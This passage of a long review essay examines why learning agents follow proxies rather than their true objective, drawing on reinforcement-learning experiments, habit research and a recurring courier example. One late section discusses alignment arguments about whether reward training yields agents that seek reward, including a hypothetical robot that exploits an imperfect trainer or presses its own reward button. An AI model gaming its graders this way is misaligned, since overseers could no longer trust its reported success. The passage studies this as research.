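When the food was hidden, the bird with the true reward ate fewer than two worms on average in 200,000 steps, about 700 times fewer than the roughly 1,200 eaten by a bird that moved at random. It did so badly because its model predicts what will happen next from what the bird observes now and has no record of where the bird has just been. Suppose the bird has sometimes found a worm at the end of the top corridor. Its model then predicts some chance of finding one whenever the bird steps onto that square. But a worm stays where it is until the bird eats it, so if the square was empty a moment ago, it is still empty. The bird can't take this into account and tends to get stuck checking the same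 place repeatedly, while a bird that moves at random eventually wanders into another corridor.

Planning further ahead would not correct this, because the plan is already the best one according to the model. The best proxy gave a weight of 0.989 to the bonus for neglected actions and only 0.147 to eating. Sorg explains that the bonus must outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby. With the bonus, the bird ate about 65% as much as the comparison agent, which kept track of where it had already looked.

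In the third experiment, two squares in the middle of the grid formed a dark room, and the bird couldn't tell which of the two it was on. Because it had sometimes left the room at the top and sometimes at the bottom, its model predicted that going in and coming out would sometimes take it to the other side. The bird with the true reward kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to cross but not crossing. It still ate about three times as much as a bird that moved at random.

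The best proxy here penalised the bird for situations where its recent predictions had been wrong. It also included a small bonus for actions the bird had rarely tried. Every prediction is poor at first, so without the bonus the bird would have avoided learning anything. With this proxy, the bird took the long way round and did almost as well as the best possible agent that stays out of the room.

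The same drive helped in a different maze, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm in a way its model could not represent. There, the bird got 0.0801 worms per step with a rounded-off version of the proxy, against 0.0335 with the true reward. This suggests that avoiding what the model predicts badly is useful in more than one maze, although Sorg and colleagues call the evidence small and preliminary. They built these mazes to expose particular weaknesses and chose the bonuses with those weaknesses in mind. They also tested a standard problem they had not designed, in which a program learns to swing up a two-part arm. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting except the one with the coarsest representation of the arm's position.

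A bird that could reason about its own ignorance would not have needed these proxies. In the hidden-food maze, the comparison agent did best by remembering which squares it had checked. If the courier allowed for how unreliable her back-street estimates are, she would stay on the main road for the sake of her parcels. Sorg notes that planning with a full account of one's own uncertainty is intractable in general, because the agent has to consider every model that might be true and everything it might learn. He shows that a simpler planner can explore efficiently if it gets a bonus for visiting places where its beliefs are uncertain. So the claim that proxies help "even with free computation" is true of an agent that plans perfectly with a flawed model. If that agent also had unlimited memory and could weigh every alternative model, the case for a proxy would be much weaker.

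### Why knowing less can predict better

Psychologists call it a less-is-more effect when a rule that ignores some information predicts better than one that uses it. Suppose the courier wants to predict how long the city road takes on each weekday. The true averages for the five weekdays have a standard deviation of 1 minute, and single trips vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. After two weeks she has two trips for each weekday. If she keeps a separate average for each day, her expected squared error in estimating that day's true average is 16/2 = 8. If she ignores the weekday and averages all ten trips, the error is 1 + 16/10 = 2.6.

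The 1 is the *bias* of the simple rule, the error that would remain no matter how much data she had, because weekdays differ. The 16/10 is its *variance*, the error from happening to have had unusual trips. The detailed rule has no bias but five times as much variance, because it divides the same data among five averages. It becomes the better rule only in the thirteenth week.

The same trade-off affects how far ahead an agent should plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study an agent that learns its model from data and then plans with it exactly. The objective has a discount factor γₑ, but the agent may plan with a smaller one, γ, which gives less weight to the distant future. It then pursues near-term reward as a proxy for long-term reward. The researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's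 loss is no more than

(γₑ − γ) Rmax / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2 Rmax / (1 − γ)²] √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

The loss is the true value that the agent gives up by following its plan instead of the best policy, measured from the starting state where that loss is greatest. Rmax is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal when planning with γ, given the known rewards.

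The first term works like a bias caused by neglecting the future. It doesn't depend on the amount of data, and it disappears when γ equals γₑ. The second works like a variance caused by errors in the learned model. It shrinks with more data but grows as the agent looks further ahead. Jiang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the agent fits its plan to chance patterns in the data. When γ is 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward in each state. If there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, so errors in predicting what follows from each action don't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, and bad data can lead the agent to the wrong one.

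The table gives the bound for two amounts of data in an example with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γₑ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, assuming all 1,024 policies remain possible.

| Planning discount factor γ | First term | Second term, n = 1,000 | Total | Second term, n = 100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 9.1 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
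| 0.9 | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With 1,000 samples, the lowest of these totals is at a discount factor of 0.7, but with 100,000 the agent should plan with the objective's own discount factor. The bound is very loose, though. It guarantees a loss of at most 8.5 when no policy in this example can lose more than 10, so it is a poor guide to what an agent will actually lose.

The researchers' experiments are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and an objective with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned from between 5 and 50 short runs of experience and then planned exactly, so computation was not a constraint. On average, the best discount factor for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. In another test, the planner had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures. It did best at an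 intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

These results show that a longer plan can be worse, whereas the previous view treats it as better but slower. If the courier doesn't know the roads well, choosing the best-looking next turn may get her parcels there sooner than following a route that depends on ten guesses.

### Trusting the less uncertain system

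In the experiments so far, the researchers supplied the proxies or chose how far ahead the agent should plan. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, consider when an animal should rely on cached values it has learned for itself. In their model, a planner and a cache each estimate the value of an action and the variance of that estimate, which measures its uncertainty. The animal uses the estimate with the lower variance. Both systems serve the same ends, and the animal relies on the cache when the cached estimate is likely to be more accurate.

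Early in training, the planner's estimates are less uncertain than the cache's because the planner makes better use of the data. Once it learns that a lever delivers food, it can immediately revise the value of every action that leads to the lever, while the cache passes the change back one step at a time. Both systems improve with practice, but some uncertainty remains in each because the animal gives old experience less weight in case the world has changed.

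On this basis alone, the planner would always control behavior. Daw and colleagues therefore assume that each step of search adds error, which they call computational noise, to the planner's estimate. In their simulations, pressing a lever is two steps from the food, and after long training the noise makes the planner's estimate more uncertain than the cached one. Going to the food tray is only one step from the food, so the planner keeps control of that action. It also keeps control of lever pressing when two actions lead to different foods, because the animal's experience is spread over more possibilities.

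This fits the devaluation results described earlier, in which long training made rats insensitive to devaluation unless they had two levers for two foods. Extensively trained rats also visit the food tray less often when the food has lost its value, as the model predicts. That result is weaker, since it was significant only when the researchers pooled their data with data from two groups of rats that had brain lesions.

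Poor data is a good reason to use an inherited or simple proxy, but not to trust a habit that the agent has only just begun to learn. With this distinction, Daw and colleagues' model is consistent with the foraging experiments. In the model, an animal with little data relies on its planner, because a cache learned from the same few experiences is even less reliable. The results on planning horizons suggest that an agent with little data should be most cautious about planning, but there the alternative is a shorter horizon, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. A bonus chosen by a designer can also help, because it can reflect knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

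The rule also leads the courier to the closed bridge. Suppose her cache values the ring road at 10 with a variance of 0.1. Her planner takes the closure into account and values the ring road at 0 with a variance of 0.3. The cache has the lower variance, so she uses its value of 10 and takes the ring road over the city road, which both systems value at 8. The rule compares the uncertainty of the two estimates but ignores how far apart they are. Daw and colleagues mention that an animal could instead average the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one. The average here would be 7.5, so the courier would take the city road.

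FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2014), in *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation*, object that the added computational noise is arbitrary. In most experiments on habit, the animal only has to learn something like "pressing this lever brings food". They find it implausible that an explicit representation of such a simple fact would be so uncertain that a habit would control behavior instead.

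On one account, habits are simple models of the world. The brain combines the predictions of several models and weights each by its evidence, the probability the model gives to what has been observed. Evidence rises with a model's accuracy and falls with its complexity, because a complex model can fit noise and then predict badly. At first, a detailed model of actions and outcomes predicts much better than a crude link between a situation and a response. In a stable environment, the crude link becomes nearly as accurate and gains the greater weight because it is simpler. If a driver's brake pedal suddenly stops working, the simple model starts to predict badly and the detailed one regains the greater weight.

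This explains why habits form even in very easy tasks, but only if, with practice, the extra detail of the complex model stops improving its predictions. In statistics, more data usually favours the more complex model, as it did for the courier's weekday averages, and FitzGerald and colleagues themselves use this to explain why people do well at tasks they have practised a lot. The condition is plausible for a rat that always gets the same pellet from the same lever, but less so for a courier whose roads sometimes close.

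FitzGerald and colleagues cite an imaging experiment in which people relied on the simple system more than its reliability alone would justify. Their theory predicts that preference, but reluctance to make an effort would also produce it. They did not simulate a devaluation test, and they describe their explanation of habits as a hypothesis that needs testing.

### Why evolution would produce desires for intermediate things

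Natural selection can act as the designer. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues replace the designer's reward with a measure of reproductive success, or fitness, then search for the inborn reward that gives a learning agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it might be born into. The best inborn reward may favour things only loosely connected with reproduction, such as exploring.

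Animals seem to have such drives from birth. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that animals learn to like exploring because it has led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned the connection. The chance to explore also keeps motivating animals when it is no longer paired with food, whereas a learned reward would normally lose its appeal.

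An animal also has only one lifetime to learn in, which can make even a badly distorted desire useful. Sorg simulated an agent that could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. The agent needed about 12,000 steps of trial and error to learn to fish. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best guiding reward made worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant, although a fish was really worth 25 worms. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but too late to benefit much. From 26,000 steps, the best reward did the opposite, making the agent dislike worms so that it didn't eat its bait. Agents whose reward kept the true preference for fish over worms took up fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

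Inborn desires can also protect an animal from its own mistakes. Sorg describes a 2006 argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about people who stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and someone who tests a belief about a snake may not survive to correct it. Suppose a hiker gains 1 by walking past a snake instead of turning back, and loses 1,000 if she gets a poisonous bite. If one in a hundred of the snakes she judges harmless would give her such a bite, walking past has an expected value of 0.99 − 10, or about −9, so she does better if fear makes her turn back even when she thinks the snake is harmless.

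Suppose an expert who is wrong only once in 10,000 cases tells her that the snake is harmless. Walking past is now worth about 0.9, but she is still afraid. She turns back even though she knows what she wants and has good information. The fear suits the usual quality of human judgement about snakes, but it doesn't adjust when better information is available. Selection favoured the fear because it increased fitness, but it usually serves the hiker's own objective too, since she wants to stay alive.

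### Who finds the proxy?

One objection is that someone has to find these proxies. Sorg and colleagues tried many guiding rewards in simulation before giving the best one to the bird, and they didn't count the computing time this took. An agent on its own would have to spend its own computing time on the search, and might do better to spend that time planning.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, tested this by putting the search for a guiding reward inside the agent. The agent has a critic, which uses the true reward to choose a guiding reward, and an actor, which plans with that guiding reward. The researchers compared this agent with an ordinary planner that used the true reward, and gave both the same computing time per decision.

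In a small foraging maze, the agent with a critic did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning further ahead with the true reward worked better, and an ordinary planner that looked 11 steps ahead acted optimally. In a larger maze, with a more efficient planner and an accurate model, the agent with a critic did better up to about 8 milliseconds per decision. When the agents had to learn their models from experience, the critic helped at every setting tested, partly because its rewards encouraged exploration, which improved the model. This supports the statistical case, since a planner with a bad model gains less from extra time.

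The approach also worked in the board game Othello. At one setting, the agent with a critic needed nearly twice as long per decision as an ordinary planner that searched equally far. It still played better than ordinary planners given the same time, because its learned rewards for holding particular squares let it search less. However, each agent played 30,000 games against a fixed opponent, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn which squares mattered.

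Searching for a proxy doesn't always succeed. In a task where a taxi had to collect and deliver passengers, no single guiding reward helped much. The critic helped only when it could choose a different subgoal for each situation, and even then it did poorly if the planner was still learning its model. As with other amortised computation, the search is more worthwhile if the agent can use the result for a long time. Natural selection is an extreme case, because the search took place over the lives of countless earlier animals, and a newborn inherits the resulting desire without doing any searching.

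Bratman and colleagues' agent is more like the courier than the foraging bird is. It holds the true objective and judges its results by it, but it chooses its actions by a proxy, which earns it more of the true reward within a limited time budget. It can also replace a proxy that has stopped working. But its critic learns from the rewards the agent receives, so, like a cache, it would adjust to a closed bridge only after some wasted trips.

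An agent can also use its own data to choose how far ahead to plan. Jiang and colleagues had a program build its model from part of its experience and test several planning horizons on the rest. The horizon it chose did nearly as well as the best fixed one, whatever the amount of data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how large its model's errors are around each state and plans less far ahead where they are large. It learned more efficiently than the comparison methods.

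A drive to stay on familiar roads helps the courier because most of her predictions about other roads are poor, but it harms her on the morning when the dispatcher gives her a reliable report that the bridge is closed. If she had also learned which of her predictions to trust, she could keep avoiding the back streets and still act on the dispatcher's report.

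## The view that learning strengthens whatever worked

A professor walks to work thinking about his research and goes to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) use this example to introduce the question of how habits and goals guide what people do. The example is hard to explain with the first two views, because he knows the building well and a second's thought would have sent him to another door.

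A third explanation is that learning strengthened whatever sent the professor to that entrance, because every time he walked to it he got inside. On this view, a proxy exists because it preceded success, whether or not it saves effort or makes up for a poor model. The professor's wish to reach his office may have guided those earlier walks, but learning could have strengthened his tendency to walk there without strengthening the influence of the wish.

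### Credit for predicting reward

How much influence the goal gains depends on the learning rule. Suppose the courier can be led onto the ring road either by the sight of the junction or by the thought that this road will get her parcels delivered on time. As long as the bridge is open, both always lead her to the same choice.

The prediction-error rule described earlier keeps one value for each action in each state. A learner that notices several features of a situation can instead give each feature a weight and add the weights together:

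wᵢ ← wᵢ + η δ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 otherwise, η is the learning rate, and δ is the reward minus the total weight of the features present. Suppose that in her first weeks the courier follows a colleague's van without knowing where the parcels are going. Only the junction is present as a feature, and its weight rises to 10, the value of the reward. Then she learns the addresses and starts to think of the parcels when she sees the junction. The reward is still 10, which the junction's weight already matches, so δ is 0 and the thought of the parcels never gains any weight. If both features had been present from the first day, each would have ended with a weight of 5.

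This changes if the bridge is closed and she drives to the barrier without expecting to deliver on time. Only the junction is present, and the reward is 0, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the junction's weight falls from 10 to 5. On the next open morning both features are present, the error is 5, and each gains 2.5. After enough mornings of both kinds, the thought of the parcels has all the weight and the junction has none. The rule therefore gives weight to the goal when the goal predicts something that the cue doesn't.

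### Strength from repetition alone

Prediction-error learning depends on rewards, even if it doesn't use the agent's present goals. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that this dependence makes it a poor account of habit, because habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes. The article allows that reward learning may be one way habits develop. Some researchers have proposed a simpler rule, in which doing something makes the agent more likely to do it again, whatever the outcome.

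Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, use a model of this kind. It counts how often a person has performed each sequence of actions and combines the count with a judgement of how well the sequence serves the current goal:

P(sequence | reward) ∝ P(reward | sequence) × P(sequence)

The first factor on the right comes from planning and the second from the count. Suppose the courier has taken the ring road 249 times and the city road once. On the morning of the closure, her planning favours the city road by 50 to 1, but the count favours the ring road by 249 to 1. The product favours the ring road by about 5 to 1, so her habit outweighs her planning even though she has used her goal and the dispatcher's news correctly.

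Under this rule, pursuing a goal can start a habit if it leads to the same action often enough, but the habit contains no record of the goal. A wasted trip doesn't weaken the habit, because driving to the barrier still counts as another ring-road trip. The habit weakens only as she repeats something else.

Legler and colleagues tested the model on 70 people, who moved a character around a five-by-five grid to collect points. In each of 320 rounds they had six seconds to make four moves, and they earned more the closer their total came to a target. The screen highlighted one default sequence whose total stayed the same while the target changed. The default was among the best choices in about 44% of rounds. In the rest, a better sequence was always available, and when the default's total was furthest from the target, it earned only about half the maximum reward. A model that combined planning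 with repetition explained people's choices best, though the strength of the bias toward repetition varied considerably between people.

The result is evidence that repetition affects choice, but it doesn't show that the effect would persist when thinking is easy, because planning four moves in six seconds is hard. The experimenters also encouraged use of the default by highlighting it and sometimes paying a bonus for it, and they were not trying to test how habits form.

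### The policy gradient

Engineers train many game-playing programs and language models with a third kind of rule, the policy gradient. A policy with parameters θ gives each action *a* in situation *s* a probability π(a | s). In the simplest version, after an action earns a reward *r*, the rule changes the parameters by

θ ← θ + η r ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the probability of that action fastest. A parameter that had no effect on the action's probability has a gradient of zero and doesn't change. The rule therefore strengthens the computations that helped produce a rewarded action, whether or not they represented the goal.

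Suppose the courier takes the ring road with probability

p = σ(c + gx), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

*c* is the strength of her response to the junction, and *g* is the strength of her response to the thought of the parcels. The signal from that thought, *x*, is +0.5 when she expects the ring road to be on time and −0.5 when she expects it to be late. The junction's signal is always 1, so it is twice as strong. To keep the arithmetic simple, an on-time delivery earns 1 and a late one earns 0, and only the ring road is on time when the bridge is open and only the city road when the bridge is closed.

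Both strengths start at 0. Each time she takes the ring road on an open morning, *c* rises by η(1 − p) and *g* by half as much. By the time she takes the ring road on 99% of open mornings, *c* is about 3.7 and *g* about 1.8. When the bridge then closes for the first time, she understands the news, so *x* changes to −0.5, but her chance of taking the ring road is still 94%. The junction's signal was twice as strong, and the rule also strengthened its connection to the choice twice as fast, so it ended up with four times the influence. If the two signals had been equally strong, her chance of taking the closed road would have been 50%.

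Closed mornings during training would have separated the two influences. When she takes the city road on such a morning and delivers on time, the rule lowers *c* and raises *g*. But she has a 94% chance of taking the ring road, so she would take the city road on only about one closed morning in seventeen. Versions of the rule that compare each reward with an average can also learn from failed trips, but when an action is already very likely, each failure changes the parameters only slightly, so a well-established response can be slow to correct even when it has become harmful.

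The same kind of learning might shape the decision to think. Kool et al. (2018) propose that people learn one value for planning and another for relying on habit, based on the rewards and effort each has brought. A courier whose planning has changed nothing on 249 mornings out of 250 would have learned a low value for planning at the depot. She might then skip it on the one morning when it would help, even with plenty of time.

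### How a means comes to be wanted for itself

Learning may also turn a means into a drive. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives often outlive the needs they grew from, and called this *functional autonomy*. In one of his examples, a man goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he no longer needs the money but still longs for the sea.

Ordinary reward learning doesn't easily explain how a motive becomes independent of the reward that created it. If the sea was attractive only because it led to wages, its value should fall once the wages stop, as the courier's cached value falls after enough wasted trips. For the motive to last, something has to prevent that correction.

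*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulates one way this could happen. A program moves around a small grid, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. Each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and there are no other rewards. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves. An ordinary learning program soon stops reaching the green square, since moving now brings only penalties. A second program uses the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model that predicts them. After the caregiver leaves, it rewards itself with the model's predictions and keeps reaching the green square as often as a program that still has its caregiver.

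The program learned the internal reward from the caregiver but no longer needs the caregiver's approval to keep it. The internal reward can also guide new learning. After training in grids with one obstacle, the program used it to improve in grids with five. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the internal model only a twelfth of the data, the program learned to move in loops that earned more and more internal reward, and it reached the caregiver's goal, the green square, less often.

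The courier in the earlier example, who gets a reward of 8 just from being on the ring road, might have come to enjoy the road because it led to praise for punctual deliveries. If her enjoyment no longer depends on the praise, a closed bridge will make her late without making the road less attractive to her. The simulation shows that a separate, stored reward is enough to produce a lasting drive, but not that people's drives form this way.

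### Choosing goals by habit

Habit may also influence which goal a person pursues, while the person still plans how to reach it. Kool et al. give the example of a journalist who has to find out the news, consult an editor, get interviews and write a draft every day. Interviewing a president takes very different actions from interviewing a dissident, so the journalist has to plan each interview. But getting interviews was a valuable goal yesterday and will probably be one today, so the journalist can choose that goal from memory.

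In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) tested whether people choose goals this way. They adapted the two-step task, a shorter version of the game that Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues used to study how far ahead people plan. In one version, participants saw two of four options at a time. Options 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and options 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. Each option also had the same small chance of leading to a green state instead.

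Rounds in which a participant got the green state helped separate the three explanations. Suppose someone chose option 1 to reach blue, arrived at green by chance and found a reward there. A planner would learn that green was currently worth more, but this wouldn't help with the first choice in the next round, because all four options lead to green equally often. A learner that stores values for individual actions would become more likely to choose option 1 again, but no more likely to choose option 3. If the reward instead strengthened the goal of reaching blue, the participant would become more likely to choose both options.

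Participants did choose option 3 more often after such a reward, and Kool et al. report this effect in several experiments. The reward strengthened the goal the person was pursuing when it arrived, even though the person had not reached that goal, as we would expect if learning gives credit to whatever preceded success. The result also shows that people can choose actions flexibly to pursue a goal they chose out of habit, so planning is not a reliable sign that the true objective is guiding behavior.

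Kool et al. themselves explain habitual goal selection as a way to save effort, since nobody could evaluate every possible goal. They predict that people would rely on it less if more money were at stake. If learned goals kept the same influence however high the stakes, that would clearly favor the third view over the first. The experiments described here did not vary the stakes.

A later experiment found that rewards have lasting effects on goals, but without the inflexibility of a habit. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) showed people clouds of moving coloured shapes. A symbol told them which rule to follow, which was to judge the colour, the shape or the direction. Correct answers earned money 85% of the time under one rule and 15% of the time under the other two. After almost 600 trials and a six-minute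 break, participants did 192 more trials, knowing they could no longer earn anything. They were still more accurate, and about 1.7% faster, with the rule that had paid more often.

If following that rule had become a habit, it should also have interfered when people had to use another rule. Ballard and colleagues found no reliable sign of this among the 85 people whose final trials they could analyse. Reward had made one rule easier to follow, but participants could still follow the others when the symbol indicated them. The symbol appeared on every trial, though, so participants never had to choose a rule themselves.

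### Organisms as executors of adaptations

Natural selection produces something similar on a much longer timescale. Read the Sequences calls organisms "adaptation-executers" because they do whatever helped their ancestors reproduce, without aiming at reproduction. Like the bottle cap mentioned earlier, a Phillips screwdriver doesn't contain its designer's purpose, so it doesn't change shape to fit a flat-head screw.

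Taste buds add a second stage. They affect eating indirectly, by making the eater want similar food in future. Selection produced the taste buds, the taste buds cause a person to like chocolate, and the person then plans to buy some. The plan may be excellent, but it serves a desire two steps away from reproductive success. Overeating hasn't been a common problem for long enough for selection to have changed the taste buds much.

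Saying that an organism carries out adaptations and saying that it maximises fitness lead to different predictions about unfamiliar situations, so they are not just descriptions of the same thing at different levels. A chess computer fits both kinds of description, because carrying out its instructions is how it tries to win. Even in a position it has never encountered, it compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. A taste for sugar doesn't adjust in this way to what would now spread the eater's genes, even in a shop full of cheap chocolate.

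### Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, apply the same reasoning to machines. They argue that reward is normally a tool for changing an agent and doesn't automatically become what the agent wants. By their test, an agent wants reward if it would rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting the reward.

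Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a warehouse robot puts a parcel on the right shelf, and each press triggers a policy-gradient update. At that moment the robot's network is processing parcels, shelves and the routes between them, so the update strengthens those computations. Later the robot may learn that the button changes its parameters. It then has accurate knowledge of what training selects for, but that knowledge played no part in its earlier successes, so the updates have not strengthened any tendency to act on it.

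Selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that pursues reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. In the maze where every door is red, an agent that wants doors, one that wants red things and one that wants reward all get the same score. Evolution likewise selected for reproduction without making people aim at it. Those who hold this view conclude that we can't infer what an agent wants from a high training score alone.

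A related account, called shard theory by its supporters, holds that learning produces many separate desires, each active mainly in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. The courier's liking for the ring road becomes active at the depot, and her concern for customers becomes active at their doors. If a customer asks what matters in her job, she can sincerely say that it is delivering parcels on time, but back at the depot her liking for the ring road has more influence. This would explain how someone can state an objective honestly and then act against it.

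Critics answer that sophisticated agents will learn to seek reward because doing so gets them more of it. No trainer gives perfect rewards. If the trainer sometimes presses the button for a parcel that only looks correctly shelved, a robot that thinks about what the trainer will reward gets more reward than one that thinks only about shelving. Training should then favour the first robot. This is a strong objection to any claim that reward-seeking is unlikely in general, since almost all real training has the imperfection that gives reward-seeking its advantage.

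The reply is that a higher score explains why training would favour such reasoning once it occurs, but not how it first occurs. A policy gradient can only strengthen computations that affect what the agent does. In the courier's equation, if the signal *x* is always 0, *g* never changes, however useful it would have been. An agent can also influence what it learns. A robot that wants to shelve parcels might foresee that pressing its own button would make it want to press buttons, and leave the button alone so that it keeps shelving parcels.

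The two sides disagree about what such a robot would use to judge its plans. If it scores them by predicted reward, as some game-playing programs do when they search ahead, a robot clever enough to foresee the update will also foresee the reward and press the button. If it scores them by desires it has already learned, it may not press it. The original argument mainly concerned policy-gradient training of agents that don't plan explicitly like this, so it applies less to programs built to search for reward. It is also weaker for language models, because they learn from a great deal of human writing before reinforcement learning begins and may already be able to think about rewards and graders when they receive their first reward.

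*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* gives a narrower, more easily defended version of the claim, which is that a policy trained with current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximise the reward function. This leaves open how often training does produce a policy that acts this way. The answer depends on which thoughts occur during training, how much reward each one brings, and how quickly it becomes more common. Researchers have begun to work out formulas for this.

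The argument about robots concerns the selection criterion, while the courier's objective is her own, but the learning rule works the same way in both cases. An agent may represent its own objective perfectly, but unless that representation helped produce rewarded actions, reinforcement has not given the representation any control over what the agent does.

### Proxies that persist when they are costly

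The learning view predicts that an agent's history matters most in whether it keeps a proxy, especially whether it has had practice in situations where the proxy and the objective called for different actions. Without that practice, the agent may keep the proxy even when thinking becomes easy, the stakes rise, or it gets reliable information. If the agent used the proxy to save effort, easier thinking or higher stakes should lead it to stop, and if it used the proxy because its model was poor, reliable information should be enough.

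*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* (Sharp, Russek and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied on a harmful proxy even when they could see their current goal. In each round, 192 participants chose between two options, either of which might produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. In some rounds, a gold circle earned a point and a black one was worth nothing. In others, a black circle lost a point and a gold one was worth nothing. These values stayed on screen while participants chose. Afterwards they saw what both options had produced, so they had no reason to try the worse option just to learn about it.

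Even when only gold counted, participants tended to avoid an option that had just produced a black circle. Evidence for the opposite mistake, pursuing gold when only black counted, was weaker. Both mistakes lowered scores. In simulations, an agent that always followed the displayed goal scored about 40% more than one that pursued gold and avoided black in every round.

Sharp and colleagues suggest that people did this to avoid the effort of switching between goals. Some of their results fit that explanation. When rounds that paid for gold became more common, participants put more planning into getting gold, where planning would earn the most. But when rounds that punished black became rarer, they did not significantly reduce their avoidance of it. If they were only saving effort, they should have avoided black less, whereas a learned aversion could persist. However, the lack of a significant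 reduction is not strong evidence that there was none, and people may also have avoided black because losses matter more to them than equal gains.

Studies of rats suggest that habits with bad consequences don't last long if the animal experiences those consequences. Balleine and Dezfouli note that if pressing the lever still delivers the devalued food, even an extensively trained rat soon presses less, about as quickly as a moderately trained one. This counts against the idea that long practice makes a habit insensitive to its consequences.

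The same research also suggests that the correction comes from the brain's goal-directed system. Balleine and Dezfouli report that when experimenters damage or switch off the brain network for goal-directed control, rats are more likely to keep pressing for food they won't eat. If the bad outcome directly erased the habit, disabling the network should make little difference. The finding fits better with a habit that remains in place while the goal-directed system suppresses it. A rule based on repetition predicts something similar, since a bad outcome alone doesn't reduce the count of past repetitions.

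The learning view can be made to fit almost any behaviour after the fact, because reinforcement can strengthen a cue, a habit, a desire or an accurate picture of the goal. To test the view, researchers need to know or control what the agent learned from. They could, for example, train two groups until both perform equally well, but let only one group practise in cases where the usual response fails. Both groups would then get the same accurate information about a change and unlimited time to respond. If the group without that practice kept using the old response much more often, neither effort nor bad information would explain the difference. If both groups switched at once, there would be little need for learning as a third explanation.

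## The view that capable agents come to act from the goal itself

On the fourth view, an agent whose circumstances keep changing comes to act from its objective because no substitute keeps working. A courier who drives the same route for years can usually rely on habit. But if an agency sends her to a different city every week, the ring road may be quickest in one, the back streets in another, and walking in a third. No preference for a kind of road serves her in all of them, and all her good days have in common is that the parcels arrived on time.

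### The argument from variety

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* applies this reasoning to any agent shaped by training or evolution. A wrapper-mind is a mind whose abilities all serve one fixed goal. The essay responds to critics of the idea, such as nostalgebraist (2022) in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*.

The argument has three premises. First, a shaping process keeps changing an agent as long as the agent does poorly on the selection criterion, and changes it less as it improves. Second, the agent meets many situations, including some unlike any it has met before. Third, any proxy the agent might pursue favors a different action than the criterion does in at least one of those situations. An agent with a proxy will therefore keep doing poorly somewhere, and the process will keep correcting it until it represents and acts on the criterion itself.

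The essay also claims that such an agent would pursue nothing but its goal. Training sometimes leaves an agent with very few resources. Spending them on any other interest then lowers its score, so training should gradually remove those interests. The courier example holds without this second claim, because she could love music and still choose her roads by asking when the parcels will arrive.

The essay concedes that working from a goal is slow and that a *local heuristic*, a way of acting that earns reward in one kind of situation without reasoning about reward, is often as good and much faster. A calculator, for example, needs no goal to add correctly. Real training may also stop halfway, as the essay suggests evolution may have done with humans.

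The step from "every proxy fails somewhere" to "training will correct it" needs the most care, because an agent meets only a finite number of situations and training can correct only the failures that happen. If the river bridge is the only thing that ever goes wrong, and it closes on one morning in 250, a courier has a 37% chance of getting through a whole working year without a closure. After such a year, nothing would have corrected her preference, even though it would fail on a morning when the bridge was closed.

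Now suppose that 1,000 different problems can make her usual route the wrong one, each on one morning in 10,000 and never two at once. Her usual route is then wrong on one morning in ten, so she gets plenty of correction. Yet after 1,000 mornings she has met only about 95 of the problems. If she has stored a separate rule for each of those, there is still a 9% chance that she will meet a problem she has no rule for the next morning. After 10,000 mornings, or forty working years, the chance is still almost 4%. A courier with a good map who works out her route from the objective can deal with all 1,000 problems, including those she has never met.

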